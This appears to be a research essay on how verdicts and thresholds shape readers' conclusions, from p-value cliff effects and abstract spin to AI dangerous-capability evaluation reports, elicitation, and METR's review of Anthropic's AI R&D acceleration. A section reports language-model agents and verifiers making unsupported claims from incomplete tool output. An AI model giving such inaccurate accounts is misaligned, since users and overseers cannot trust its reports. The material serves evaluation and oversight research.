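McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, asked researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields to interpret short summaries of hypothetical studies. In one summary, one group of terminal cancer patients wrote every day about their own blessings and a second group wrote about other people's misfortunes. The first group lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and the second 7.5. Respondents saw the summary once with p = 0.01 and once with p = 0.27. Each time they chose one of four statements: the first group tended to live longer, the second group did, lifespans did not differ, or the results were inconclusive.

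Other respondents read that 52 percent of patients who took drug A recovered, compared with 44 percent of those who took drug B. They then had to say which drug gave a new patient from the same population the better chance of recovery. *Hypothesis Testing and Confidence Interval Misinterpretations among Psychology Researchers and Students*, a review of 32 studies, reports the results for the editorial boards of three psychology journals.

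| Editorial board | Members | Question | Chose the group or drug with the better result, p = 0.01 | Same choice, p = 0.26 or 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* | 54 | Which patients lived longer? | 87% | 17% |
| *Cognition* | 31 | Which drug is better for a new patient? | 87% | 35% |
| *Social Psychological and Personality Science* | 33 | Which drug is better for a new patient? | 88% | 15% |

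The question about cancer patients concerned only the people in the study, and 8.2 is greater than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Critics have called it a trick question, because researchers expect to be asked about patients in general. If the question is read that way, "inconclusive" is a defensible answer when p = 0.27, and 46 percent of the *Psychological Science* board gave it. But 37 percent said lifespans did not differ, which is wrong on either reading. On the other two boards, 10 and 33 percent said the drugs were equally good.

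Respondents used the evidence better when they had to make a decision. The two boards that read about the drugs also said which one they would take to maximise their own chance of recovery. With p = 0.26, 65 percent of the *Cognition* board and 58 percent of the other board chose drug A, far more than had called it the better drug for a new patient. The rest were indifferent, which is hard to justify because, for someone with no earlier opinion about the drugs, a p-value of 0.26 corresponds to a chance of roughly 87 percent that drug A is better.

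More training doesn't seem to help. A second paper by McShane and Gal, *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017), found that statisticians also tend to judge evidence by whether p is above or below 0.05. They had all published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to Cabreros's *Science doesn't need to be so complicated*. *A weapon of math destruction* (2017) quotes a passage from the 2016 paper reporting that undergraduates with no statistical training were less likely to make these errors. That suggests researchers learn the habit, at least in part.

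In *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem*, Gelman and Carlin (2017) blame researchers' broader habit of demanding more certainty than their data can supply, rather than the p-value itself. If they are right, researchers who stop using p-values may still demand too much certainty from a faithfulness score.

None of the summaries quoted here called a result "significant" or "not significant". Respondents saw a p-value and either both averages or both recovery rates, and supplied the verdict themselves. Leaving the verdict out of a report therefore doesn't stop readers from thinking in two categories, at least when the report contains a number with a well-known threshold.

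### The drop in confidence at 0.05

Psychologists use the term "cliff effect" for a sudden fall in confidence in a result as its p-value rises past 0.05. In 1963 Rosenthal and Gaito asked 19 psychology staff and graduate students to rate their confidence in results with various p-values. For 84 percent of them, confidence fell more between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15.

An average can exaggerate how common the cliff effect is. In 2001, Poitevineau and Lecoutre found a cliff in the average confidence ratings of 18 researchers, but most of it came from four people who had almost complete confidence for p-values below 0.05 and almost none above it. The other 14 lowered their confidence more gradually.

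Two studies suggest that confidence intervals don't remove the cliff in readers' confidence at p = 0.05, although many reformers hoped they would. When Hoekstra and colleagues tested 65 doctoral students in 2012, the students' confidence that an effect existed fell by about 14 points out of 100 between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06 when they saw p-values, and by about 17 points when they saw the equivalent intervals. Lai found in 2010 that 21 percent of researchers who saw p-values showed a full or moderate cliff, compared with 32 percent of those who saw intervals, although he didn't assign people to the two versions at random.

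In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) showed 113 researchers the results of an imaginary drug trial and asked them to rate, on a slider from 0 to 1, how confident they were that the drug increased body weight. Every researcher saw the same eight p-values, from 0.001 to 0.8, in each of four displays. One was text with a p-value and an interval, and another was the usual interval drawn as a line with end caps. The "gradient" display was a coloured bar that faded beyond the 95 percent limits. The "violin" display also faded, and it narrowed away from the estimate.

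In a second experiment, 37 researchers compared the intervals of a treatment group and a control group. A violin plot with a few distinct colour bands replaced the text.

| Display | Average drop in confidence from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06, one group | Same drop, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value and interval | 0.19 | not tested |
| Ordinary interval | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.01 |
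| Violin | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Violin with distinct bands | not tested | 0.06 |

The drops in the first experiment are far larger than the evidence warrants. For a reader with no prior opinion, the probability that the effect is positive is 1 − p/2, which falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. Even with the gradient display, the average drop in confidence was ten times that size, though people may not use a confidence slider as a probability scale. After adjusting for individual differences, Helske and colleagues estimated the drop at 0.29 for the ordinary interval and about half that, 0.15, for both the gradient and the violin.

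In the second experiment there was no clear cliff to remove. This could be chance, since the sample was small, or it may be because readers can see at a glance whether one interval includes zero, but not whether two groups differ significantly. If so, a cliff appears where readers can easily see the threshold, and a tool that draws its pass mark across a chart would encourage one.

The effect among researchers is probably larger than these figures, because Helske and colleagues recruited partly through a group whose members argue against this kind of thinking. Even so, the participants who worked in statistics and machine learning had the largest cliffs of any field.

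### Do intervals help people combine studies?

Supporters of complete results also want readers to combine studies instead of counting passes and fails. In 2010 Coulson and colleagues tested this on 330 psychologists and medical researchers, using two fictional trials of an insomnia treatment. One found an advantage of 3.61 over the current treatment (interval 0.61 to 6.61) and the other found 2.23 (−1.41 to 5.87). Only the first is significant, but the trials agree well. Combined, they give an advantage of about 3.0 (about 0.8 to 5.3).

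Respondents saw the results as either intervals or p-values and wrote down the main conclusion. Of those who saw intervals, 64 percent described the trials as similar or consistent, compared with 48 percent of those who saw p-values. Intervals helped, but many readers still read them as verdicts. In 44 percent of the answers about intervals, the respondent mentioned significance, a null hypothesis or whether the interval included zero. The benefit also depended on the measure. When Coulson and colleagues had the psychologists in the sample rate the trials' consistency on a seven-point scale, those who saw p-values gave slightly higher ratings.

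### Favourable wording

The "permitted conclusion" line in a full report entry is useful only if wording affects what people believe. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron et al., 2014) tested this in a randomised trial with 300 clinicians. Half of them read a published cancer-trial abstract with spin, meaning that it presented the treatment favourably although the main outcome was not significant. The other half read an abstract rewritten to remove the spin.

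The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (interval 0.07 to 1.35), about a quarter of a standard deviation. Although clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment more highly, they rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong.

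Patients and their caregivers seem easier to influence than clinicians, though the comparison is rough because the texts were different. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* reports differences of 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points in patients' and caregivers' responses to news stories with and without spin.

Some of the abstracts with spin left out the main outcome or gave only the favourable secondary ones, so the rewritten versions could contain more information as well as more careful language. The trial shows that a better abstract leads readers to more cautious conclusions, but not whether the added information or the more careful language was responsible.

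Telling authors to write differently has had little effect in at least one field. *The Continued Prevalence of Dichotomous Inferences at CHI* (Besançon and Dragicevic, 2019) examined eight years of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, and concluded that calls to stop sorting evidence into "sufficient" and "insufficient" had not influenced them. The survey didn't examine what readers conclude. Authors also don't have a free choice in how they report results. In a comment published with Cabreros's article, the ecologist Cassie Freund says a journal sent back a paper she had submitted with intervals and no p-values, partly because the reviewers wanted p-values. Changing what a measuring tool prints by default might work better than advice, since authors tend to copy the output, but none of these studies tested that.

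### When the reader is a language model

Language-model agents now read a lot of tool output before any person does. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions about an archive of 17,807 historical documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool fetched 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772 from that year. The search had worked as designed, but the agent received only the printed text, which didn't mention the limit.

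Jeffries identified four kinds of omission and wrote ten test cases for each. Every case had two descriptions of the same tool result, one with the omission and one that included the missing information. Three models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table gives the share of answers that contained an unsupported claim in the 32 cases Jeffries had not used to refine the grading.

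| Defect | What the original text left out | Original wording | Repaired wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The tool had searched only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | The list contained only some of the matches | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | The number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

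The completeness figure starts lower because the grading allowed an agent to say "the search returned 20" but not that the archive contained 20.

In the provenance cases, the user wanted a scan number, and the tool's output contained only a document number. The repaired text labelled it "doc", but the agents mostly presented it as a scan number anyway. Agents correctly said that the output contained no scan number in only 7 of 120 answers. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction, for example by rejecting a document number where it expects a scan number. In interpretability, a label in a table might not be enough either, so a tool could refuse to rank two circuits if one faithfulness score came from replacing activations with zeros and the other from replacing them with activations from other prompts.

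Many systems use a second model, a verifier, to check an agent's answer against the tool's output. Jeffries wrote one false answer for each case and gave it to three verifiers, with both the original and the repaired wording of the text. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answers in all 90 judgements with the original wording and rejected them in all 90 with the repaired wording. For provenance, acceptances fell only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

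A verifier that accepts "the archive contains exactly 20 documents" after reading "Found 20 document(s)" may be following its instructions, which are to judge whether the text supports the answer. Jeffries therefore ran a control on 46 false answers that agents had written in the scope and completeness cases. Two verifiers judged each answer under all four combinations of two questions and two amounts of evidence.

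| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool's text only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

The verifiers caught every error only when they had the facts and were asked whether the answer was correct. Asking about correctness without giving them the facts did not help, and giving them the facts while still asking about support helped only partly. But all 46 answers were false, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have caught every error, and the control doesn't measure how many true answers these verifiers would have accepted.

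Publishing everything behind a verdict, as proposed, may not stop a reviewer from accepting a weak claim. The language-model judge in Wei and colleagues' brain-imaging study had the evidence about scan sites and still accepted nearly all the claims it undermined. An automated reviewer that checks whether a paper's table supports its claim may make a similar mistake, unless someone also asks it whether the claim is true given everything in the table.

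The size of the improvement in Jeffries's study may not carry over to other systems. All the cases came from one production system and from defects Jeffries already knew about, so the rates don't show how common such errors are. The agents also had to answer after a single tool result, whereas a deployed agent can search again. Models did most of the grading, but a person who regraded a sample without seeing the models' grades agreed with them on 35 of 36 answers.

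The repaired wording also mixed facts with instructions. In one scope case, it included both the fact that the tool had searched only the first million characters and an instruction not to tell the user that the term was absent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the agent following instructions rather than understanding the limits, so a report that gave only the limits might do less well.

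### What carries over to interpretability scores

None of these experiments compared a pass-or-fail label with a complete table. The closest evidence is about p-values, which differ from interpretability scores in ways that could make readers' errors smaller or larger.

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so it can change a lot while the effect stays the same. In McShane and Gal's surveys, it distracted respondents from the numbers they should have used. Faithfulness, by contrast, measures how well a circuit performs, so someone who reads "0.87, threshold 0.90, fail" can see that the circuit came close and may be less likely to conclude that it explains nothing. But "fail" is more explicit than "p = 0.27", and respondents did badly even without such a word.

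Researchers have also spent decades learning to look for 0.05, but they have no equivalent threshold for faithfulness scores. If people learn the cliff effect through training, as the undergraduates' better answers suggest, there may not yet be one at a faithfulness of 0.9. Tools that print "pass" at 0.9 for several years could create it.

The problem Jeffries found with omitted facts should carry over more directly, because it doesn't depend on habits. Nobody can tell from "faithfulness 0.92, pass" that random circuits scored 0.90, or that the researcher tried six metrics and reported one. The effect of wording probably carries over too, but Boutron and colleagues' results suggest it may be modest for experts and larger for the public.

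These studies give some reason to doubt that readers will weigh the evidence sensibly in either format. People who see numbers without a verdict often supply their own verdict, and people who see a well-known cut-off next to more informative numbers may give the cut-off too much weight. But the form of a table matters as well as its content. Intervals improved the written conclusions in Coulson and colleagues' study, and two of Helske and colleagues' displays halved the cliff in their larger experiment.

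### An experiment on verdicts and tables

Researchers could test the remaining question by giving the same results to three randomly assigned groups. The first group would see only the verdicts, the second would see the complete table without verdicts or thresholds, and the third would see both. The second and third groups would have the same measurements, so any difference in their conclusions would come from the verdicts and thresholds. Comparing the first and third groups would show what the table adds.

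The experimenters would need to know the right answers. For exam scores, they could set a simulated model's true accuracy and generate its results. For circuits, they could build small networks with known components that perform the task. The results should include some for which a verdict is misleading and some for which it is sound.

| Result | Claim to judge | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B score 79 and 81 of 100, pass mark 80 | B is clearly better than A | Not supported, since the scores barely separate them |
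| Circuit's faithfulness is 0.92, threshold 0.90, random circuits score 0.90 | This circuit does much better than chance | False, since random circuits do almost as well |
| No harmful replies in 100 independent trials, limit of none | The failure rate is below 1 percent | Not supported, since the upper bound is about 3 percent |
| Circuit's faithfulness is 0.97, threshold 0.90, random circuits score 0.05 | This circuit does much better than chance | True |

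Without the last row, a reader who distrusted every claim would get a perfect score, as an over-strict verifier would have in Jeffries's control.

Readers should also give probabilities, because yes-or-no answers don't show how sharply their confidence changes at the threshold. Suppose the experimenters draw each model's true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 100 percent and tell the readers so. The probability that the true accuracy is at least 80 percent is about 37 percent after a score of 79 out of 100 and about 56 percent after a score of 81. A reader who sees "fail" and "pass" instead of these scores might answer 5 and 95 percent.

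The Brier score, a squared error, would penalise that overconfidence. For a model that scored 79, someone who always answers 5 percent would have an average penalty of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for someone who answers 37 percent.

Half of each group could judge whether the report supports a claim, and the other half whether the claim is true. Jeffries's control suggests that which question is asked matters for language models, and it could matter for people too. Everyone could then make a decision after being told how bad each error is, such as whether to approve a model when a wrong approval is five times as bad as a wrong refusal. McShane and Gal's respondents did better when they had to choose a drug, so a format that leads to poor descriptions might still lead to reasonable decisions.

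The experiment would need roughly 250 readers in each group to reliably detect a difference between two formats as small as the effect of spin on clinicians, about a quarter of a standard deviation. That makes 750 in total, which is a large number of interpretability researchers to recruit. Having each person judge a dozen results would reduce the noise, so fewer people would be needed. Policy staff and journalists should take part as separate samples, because they may rely on the verdict more than researchers do. Language models could be given the same test, but their results would be weak evidence about people.

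If readers given both the verdict and the table were as accurate as those given only the table, there would be little reason to omit the verdict. If they were less accurate, the verdict would be distracting them from the evidence in the table. If readers given only the verdict were nearly as accurate as the other two groups, the extra work of a full table would be hard to justify for that audience.

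The experiment should also record how long people take and what they look at. Published papers often put the table in an appendix, so a fourth group could see the verdict with a link to the table. If few of them opened the link, their conclusions would probably resemble those of the group that saw only the verdict.

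## What decisions about dangerous capabilities require

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it and which safeguards to add. Releasing the model implies that it is safe enough, so the developer can't just publish a table of results and leave the verdict to readers. Publishing the weights is usually irreversible. Reporting results without a verdict is therefore hardest to defend for these decisions, though a wrong verdict can also do the most harm here.

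### From a score to a decision

Many leading AI developers have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. These thresholds are often written as descriptions, such as "gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon". No test measures that directly, so developers test related skills and infer from the scores whether a model has reached the threshold.

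In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such tests in chemistry and biology. In one of their invented examples, science undergraduates score 60 percent on an exam about fixing failed laboratory experiments. The table extends this example into a full chain of reasoning.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model scores 52 percent | Bad prompts or missing tools lowered the score |
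| Rule-out threshold | Below 60 percent, the developer concludes that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skill | The exam covers the wrong techniques |
| Capability threshold | Without that skill, the model can't help a novice much | A novice could succeed without it |
| Decision | The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards | Users later find ways to improve the model's performance |

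Evaluators take a score below a rule-out threshold as strong evidence that a capability is absent, and a score above a rule-in threshold as strong evidence that it is present. The exam in the example has only a rule-out threshold. Because the exam is easier than real laboratory work, failing it is strong evidence that the capability is absent, but a score of 60 or more is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further tests.

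Anthropic has used the same reasoning for one group of hacking challenges. It argued that a model without the skills they test is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or to help experts much, so the challenges are suitable for ruling out danger.

The threshold also needs a margin for noise. On a 48-question exam with a 60 percent threshold, a model with a true accuracy of 65 percent would score below the threshold about a fifth of the time, and the developer would wrongly rule out the capability. If the developer ruled it out only when the whole 95 percent interval was below 60 percent, which requires the model to get at most 22 questions right, this mistake would happen less than 1 percent of the time.

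### Why a low score can be weak evidence

A rule-out threshold works only if a capable model would usually score above it. That depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance.

Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its model has a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous capability. With good elicitation, a model that has the capability scores below the threshold 5 percent of the time. With poor elicitation, it scores below the threshold 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it lacks a tool or stops early. A model without the capability scores below the threshold 95 percent of the time in both cases.

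| | Good elicitation | Poor elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable, after a low score | 5% | 39% |
| Chance that the model is capable, after a high score | 95% | 89% |

Poor elicitation hardly affects what a high score means, but it makes a low score nearly useless as evidence of safety. If releasing a dangerous model without strong safeguards is nine times as bad as adding them to a harmless one, the developer should add them whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10 percent. A low score would justify leaving them out only if the elicitation was good. Asking more questions would not make up for poor elicitation. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate below 1 percent, but only with the prompts and tools that the evaluators used.

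Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives examples of how much elicitation can matter.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind first allowed one attempt, then several |
| A set of hacking tests on a Meta model | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated Meta's tests with better elicitation |
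| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic got the lower score and METR the higher one |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the typical gap is. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. The Meta model turned out not to have dangerous hacking abilities, but a score of 5 percent did not justify that conclusion.

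A jump like DeepMind's is unsurprising, because a model that completes a task 15 percent of the time will complete it at least once in eight independent attempts 73 percent of the time (1 − 0.85^8). Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts at each research task and count one success as a pass, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time.

Scoring a model on the best of several attempts is fairer when the user can recognise which attempt succeeded. A programmer can run several versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a novice with five laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. A score based on the best of five can therefore overstate how much the model would help the novice.

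McCaslin and colleagues give invented scores for one model under three kinds of elicitation. Scaffolding is software around the model that helps it plan and use tools.

| Elicitation | Average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 42.1 to 52.5 |
| More scaffolding | 52.6% | 47.9 to 57.3 |
| More scaffolding, higher limits on time and length, best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9 to 68.5 |

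With a rule-out threshold of 60 percent, the first two rows would rule out the capability and the third would not. A developer who reported only the standard score could give a correct interval and still mislead readers about what a determined user could achieve.

Safeguards can also lower a score. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 50 percent overall but 71 percent on the questions it attempted. Anyone who got around the refusals would have a more capable model than the overall score indicates. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without their safeguards.

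### What STREAM requires

The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, and each has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. Four directly concern how a developer gets from a score to a decision.

| Topic | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a score | Whether it could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Which scores would show this and why, and whether evaluators chose those cut-offs before or after the test |
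| Elicitation | The prompting and sampling methods, tools and scaffolding | Much more detail, including how evaluators designed the prompts and the limits on time or length |
| What would have changed the conclusion | The results or other evidence that would have changed it significantly | Whether evaluators recorded this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |
| Near future | How performance might improve in the next three to six months | The reason for this prediction, and roughly when a model in the family might reach an important threshold |

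If a test isn't central to the safety assessment, the developer can get full credit on the first criterion by saying so.

McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to set thresholds before testing because this promotes impartiality. Developers often test models on tight commercial schedules, and a bad result can delay a launch, so they have a reason to move the threshold after seeing the results.

A developer can get full credit under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard without setting thresholds before the test. The developer only has to state whether they were set before or after it, much as STARD allows exploratory cut-offs if they are labeled as such. A developer could also report a poor test well, and McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard measures the quality of reporting and can't show whether a model is safe.

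Developers also need a rule for combining several tests. In another invented example, a developer raises a model's risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions:

- It beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40 percent of the time.
- Internal tests find a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
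- More than half of an expert panel think it needs the strictest safeguards.

An outsider with all five results can check the verdict. But the rule gives every condition the same weight and ignores how far a model exceeds each threshold. A model could beat experts on every benchmark and raise novices' performance by 60 points, and the rule would leave its risk level unchanged because the model met only two conditions.

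A sensible developer would override the rule in that case. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) therefore suggests that developers publish "indicative" thresholds in advance. These would show which results should raise concern, without committing the developer to a particular decision. The developer could still argue that the model is safe, but readers would know that it had crossed the threshold and could judge the argument.

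### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues compared the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. They chose these three because the reports were unusually detailed for the time. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have been following it.

The report for o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so the developers could improve their reports just by adopting each other's practices.

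None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified what results would have led to a different conclusion. Without the last two, readers can't tell whether a low score is convincing or whether the developer would have accepted a high one.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. They suggest that a score below expert level is a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but Gemini did not clearly score below the experts on any of the six tests.

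The o3 report shows how a test can be too easy to reveal an improvement. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59 percent on a virology exam with one correct choice per question. When the exam's designers later required models to select every correct choice, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that the companies rarely explain why their results indicate safety. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and scored close to the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI didn't say why these results fell short of its threshold or what result would have crossed it.

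Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests mattered to the decision. It said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and needed stronger safeguards, but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman points out that being less capable than Opus 4 doesn't make Sonnet 4 harmless. Anthropic had also said, for an earlier model, that one set of biology tests was too easy to rule anything out, but it used the tests again for Claude 4 without repeating the warning.

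| Developer | Numerical cut-offs in spring 2025 | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Indicative thresholds for internal use | Whether expert-level answers translate into real help for a novice |
| Anthropic | Published thresholds for many tests | What each threshold means and how the tests combine |
| Google DeepMind | None published | Whether the model helps consistently enough with the hardest steps |

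One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended very high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require a model to work on long tasks or learn as it goes, so a model can do well on them and still be of little practical use. This argument is reasonable, but companies should give such explanations themselves, and the same reader criticised Anthropic for not explaining its reasoning.

Missing explanations don't show that a model is dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, even though the company gave no threshold. Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports and think reporting has become more detailed over time. Their assessments also involved judgement, although in most cases two people made them independently and the companies had a chance to object.

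### Anthropic and the factor of two

The same problem arose in a 2026 dispute about whether AI was speeding up AI research. If a company's models help build their successors, new abilities may arrive faster than anyone can assess the risks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. A staff survey used as evidence had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

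METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the February report. A conclusion can therefore be right even when the published evidence doesn't support it, and a reader who has only the company's report can't tell whether it is right.

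*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It said the true figure might plausibly be higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

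On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa gives many of the figures.

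| Measure | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Indicator from the private August report | 1.97 |
| Rise in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with the earlier trend | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same comparison with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
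| Anthropic staff's informal estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

If the threshold is 2, the benchmark index gives no clear verdict. Its interval includes 2, and that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models. Most of the other assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well, but some put the factor above 2 and others below it. So the verdict depends on an analytical choice that the data can't settle, as do many of the verdicts on circuits.

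Whether the threshold is met also depends on what the factor measures. METR's figure of about 2 is for the overall pace of progress on well-specified tasks, relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If the pace doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. The result is therefore at the threshold if all progress counts, but below it if only AI's contribution counts. The estimate of 12 is for writing code, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

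Others were more willing to say whether a threshold had been crossed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the policy and METR's assessment.

A developer could also apply its threshold to the progress it expects instead of the progress it has observed, which would give it time to prepare. Suppose a factor of 2 calls for security measures that take six months to build, and the factor rises by 0.1 a month. The developer then has to start building them when the factor reaches 1.4. This rule also makes the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 less important, since a developer at 1.97 and rising should expect to reach 2 soon.

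But readers can't recompute a forecast from a table of results. The forecast also depends on unreleased models, which the developer knows far more about than anyone else. A developer could publish the expected factor, the date and the range of uncertainty so that outsiders could later compare them with what happened. STREAM's criterion on near-term predictions would produce a similar record for chemical and biological risks.

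### When the full table is secret

Developers have two main reasons to withhold evidence. Some details could help people build weapons or defeat safeguards, and others could help competitors. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the dangerous details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the public report. A developer who does this loses no credit under STREAM for the omission. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable elicitation methods.

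In November, Anthropic said that it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

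The missing evidence can affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. METR was able to publish its analysis of the benchmark index, but other evidence that influenced its judgement remains secret.

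Some redactions matter less. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who worked on it, said that METR had removed some details of a checklist, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this had affected the conclusions. A reader could treat that evaluation as nearly complete, but it would be a mistake to treat the November assessment that way.

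Outside reviewers also work under different terms. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions in the public version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

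A company that controls which results are published could bias the public record without changing any numbers. Suppose a reviewer sees ten equally good measurements, five above a threshold and five below. If the company allows only the five low ones to be published, readers will think all the evidence falls below the threshold. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI private reports, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released. A company could bias the record in the same way under that arrangement, but we can't conclude from the arrangement alone that any company did.

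In the November assessment, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This gives readers some protection against selective disclosure and lets them check more than they could if they had only the verdict.

| Question | What a reader can check |
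|---|---|
| Do the published figures support the verdict? | The benchmark figures are compatible with a factor either above or below 2 |
| Does the conclusion depend on secret evidence? | METR says that much of its most informative evidence is secret |
| Does the secret evidence favour the company? | Only METR's description and overall judgement can help |
| Would another threshold change the verdict? | Readers can try one on the published figures, but not on the redacted ones |
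| Does the reviewer ever disagree with the company? | METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate and questioned the August report's position on the early warning threshold |

The last row gives some reason to trust METR, but it does not replace the missing data. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because METR's staff did not all agree on the size of the acceleration. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

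Reviewers could also report two verdicts, one from everything they saw and one from the published evidence alone. METR came close to this in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone. For a confidential evaluation, reviewers might write: "We saw all ten measurements, of which the company published four. From those four, we would conclude that the model is below the threshold, but from all ten, we think it is probably above."
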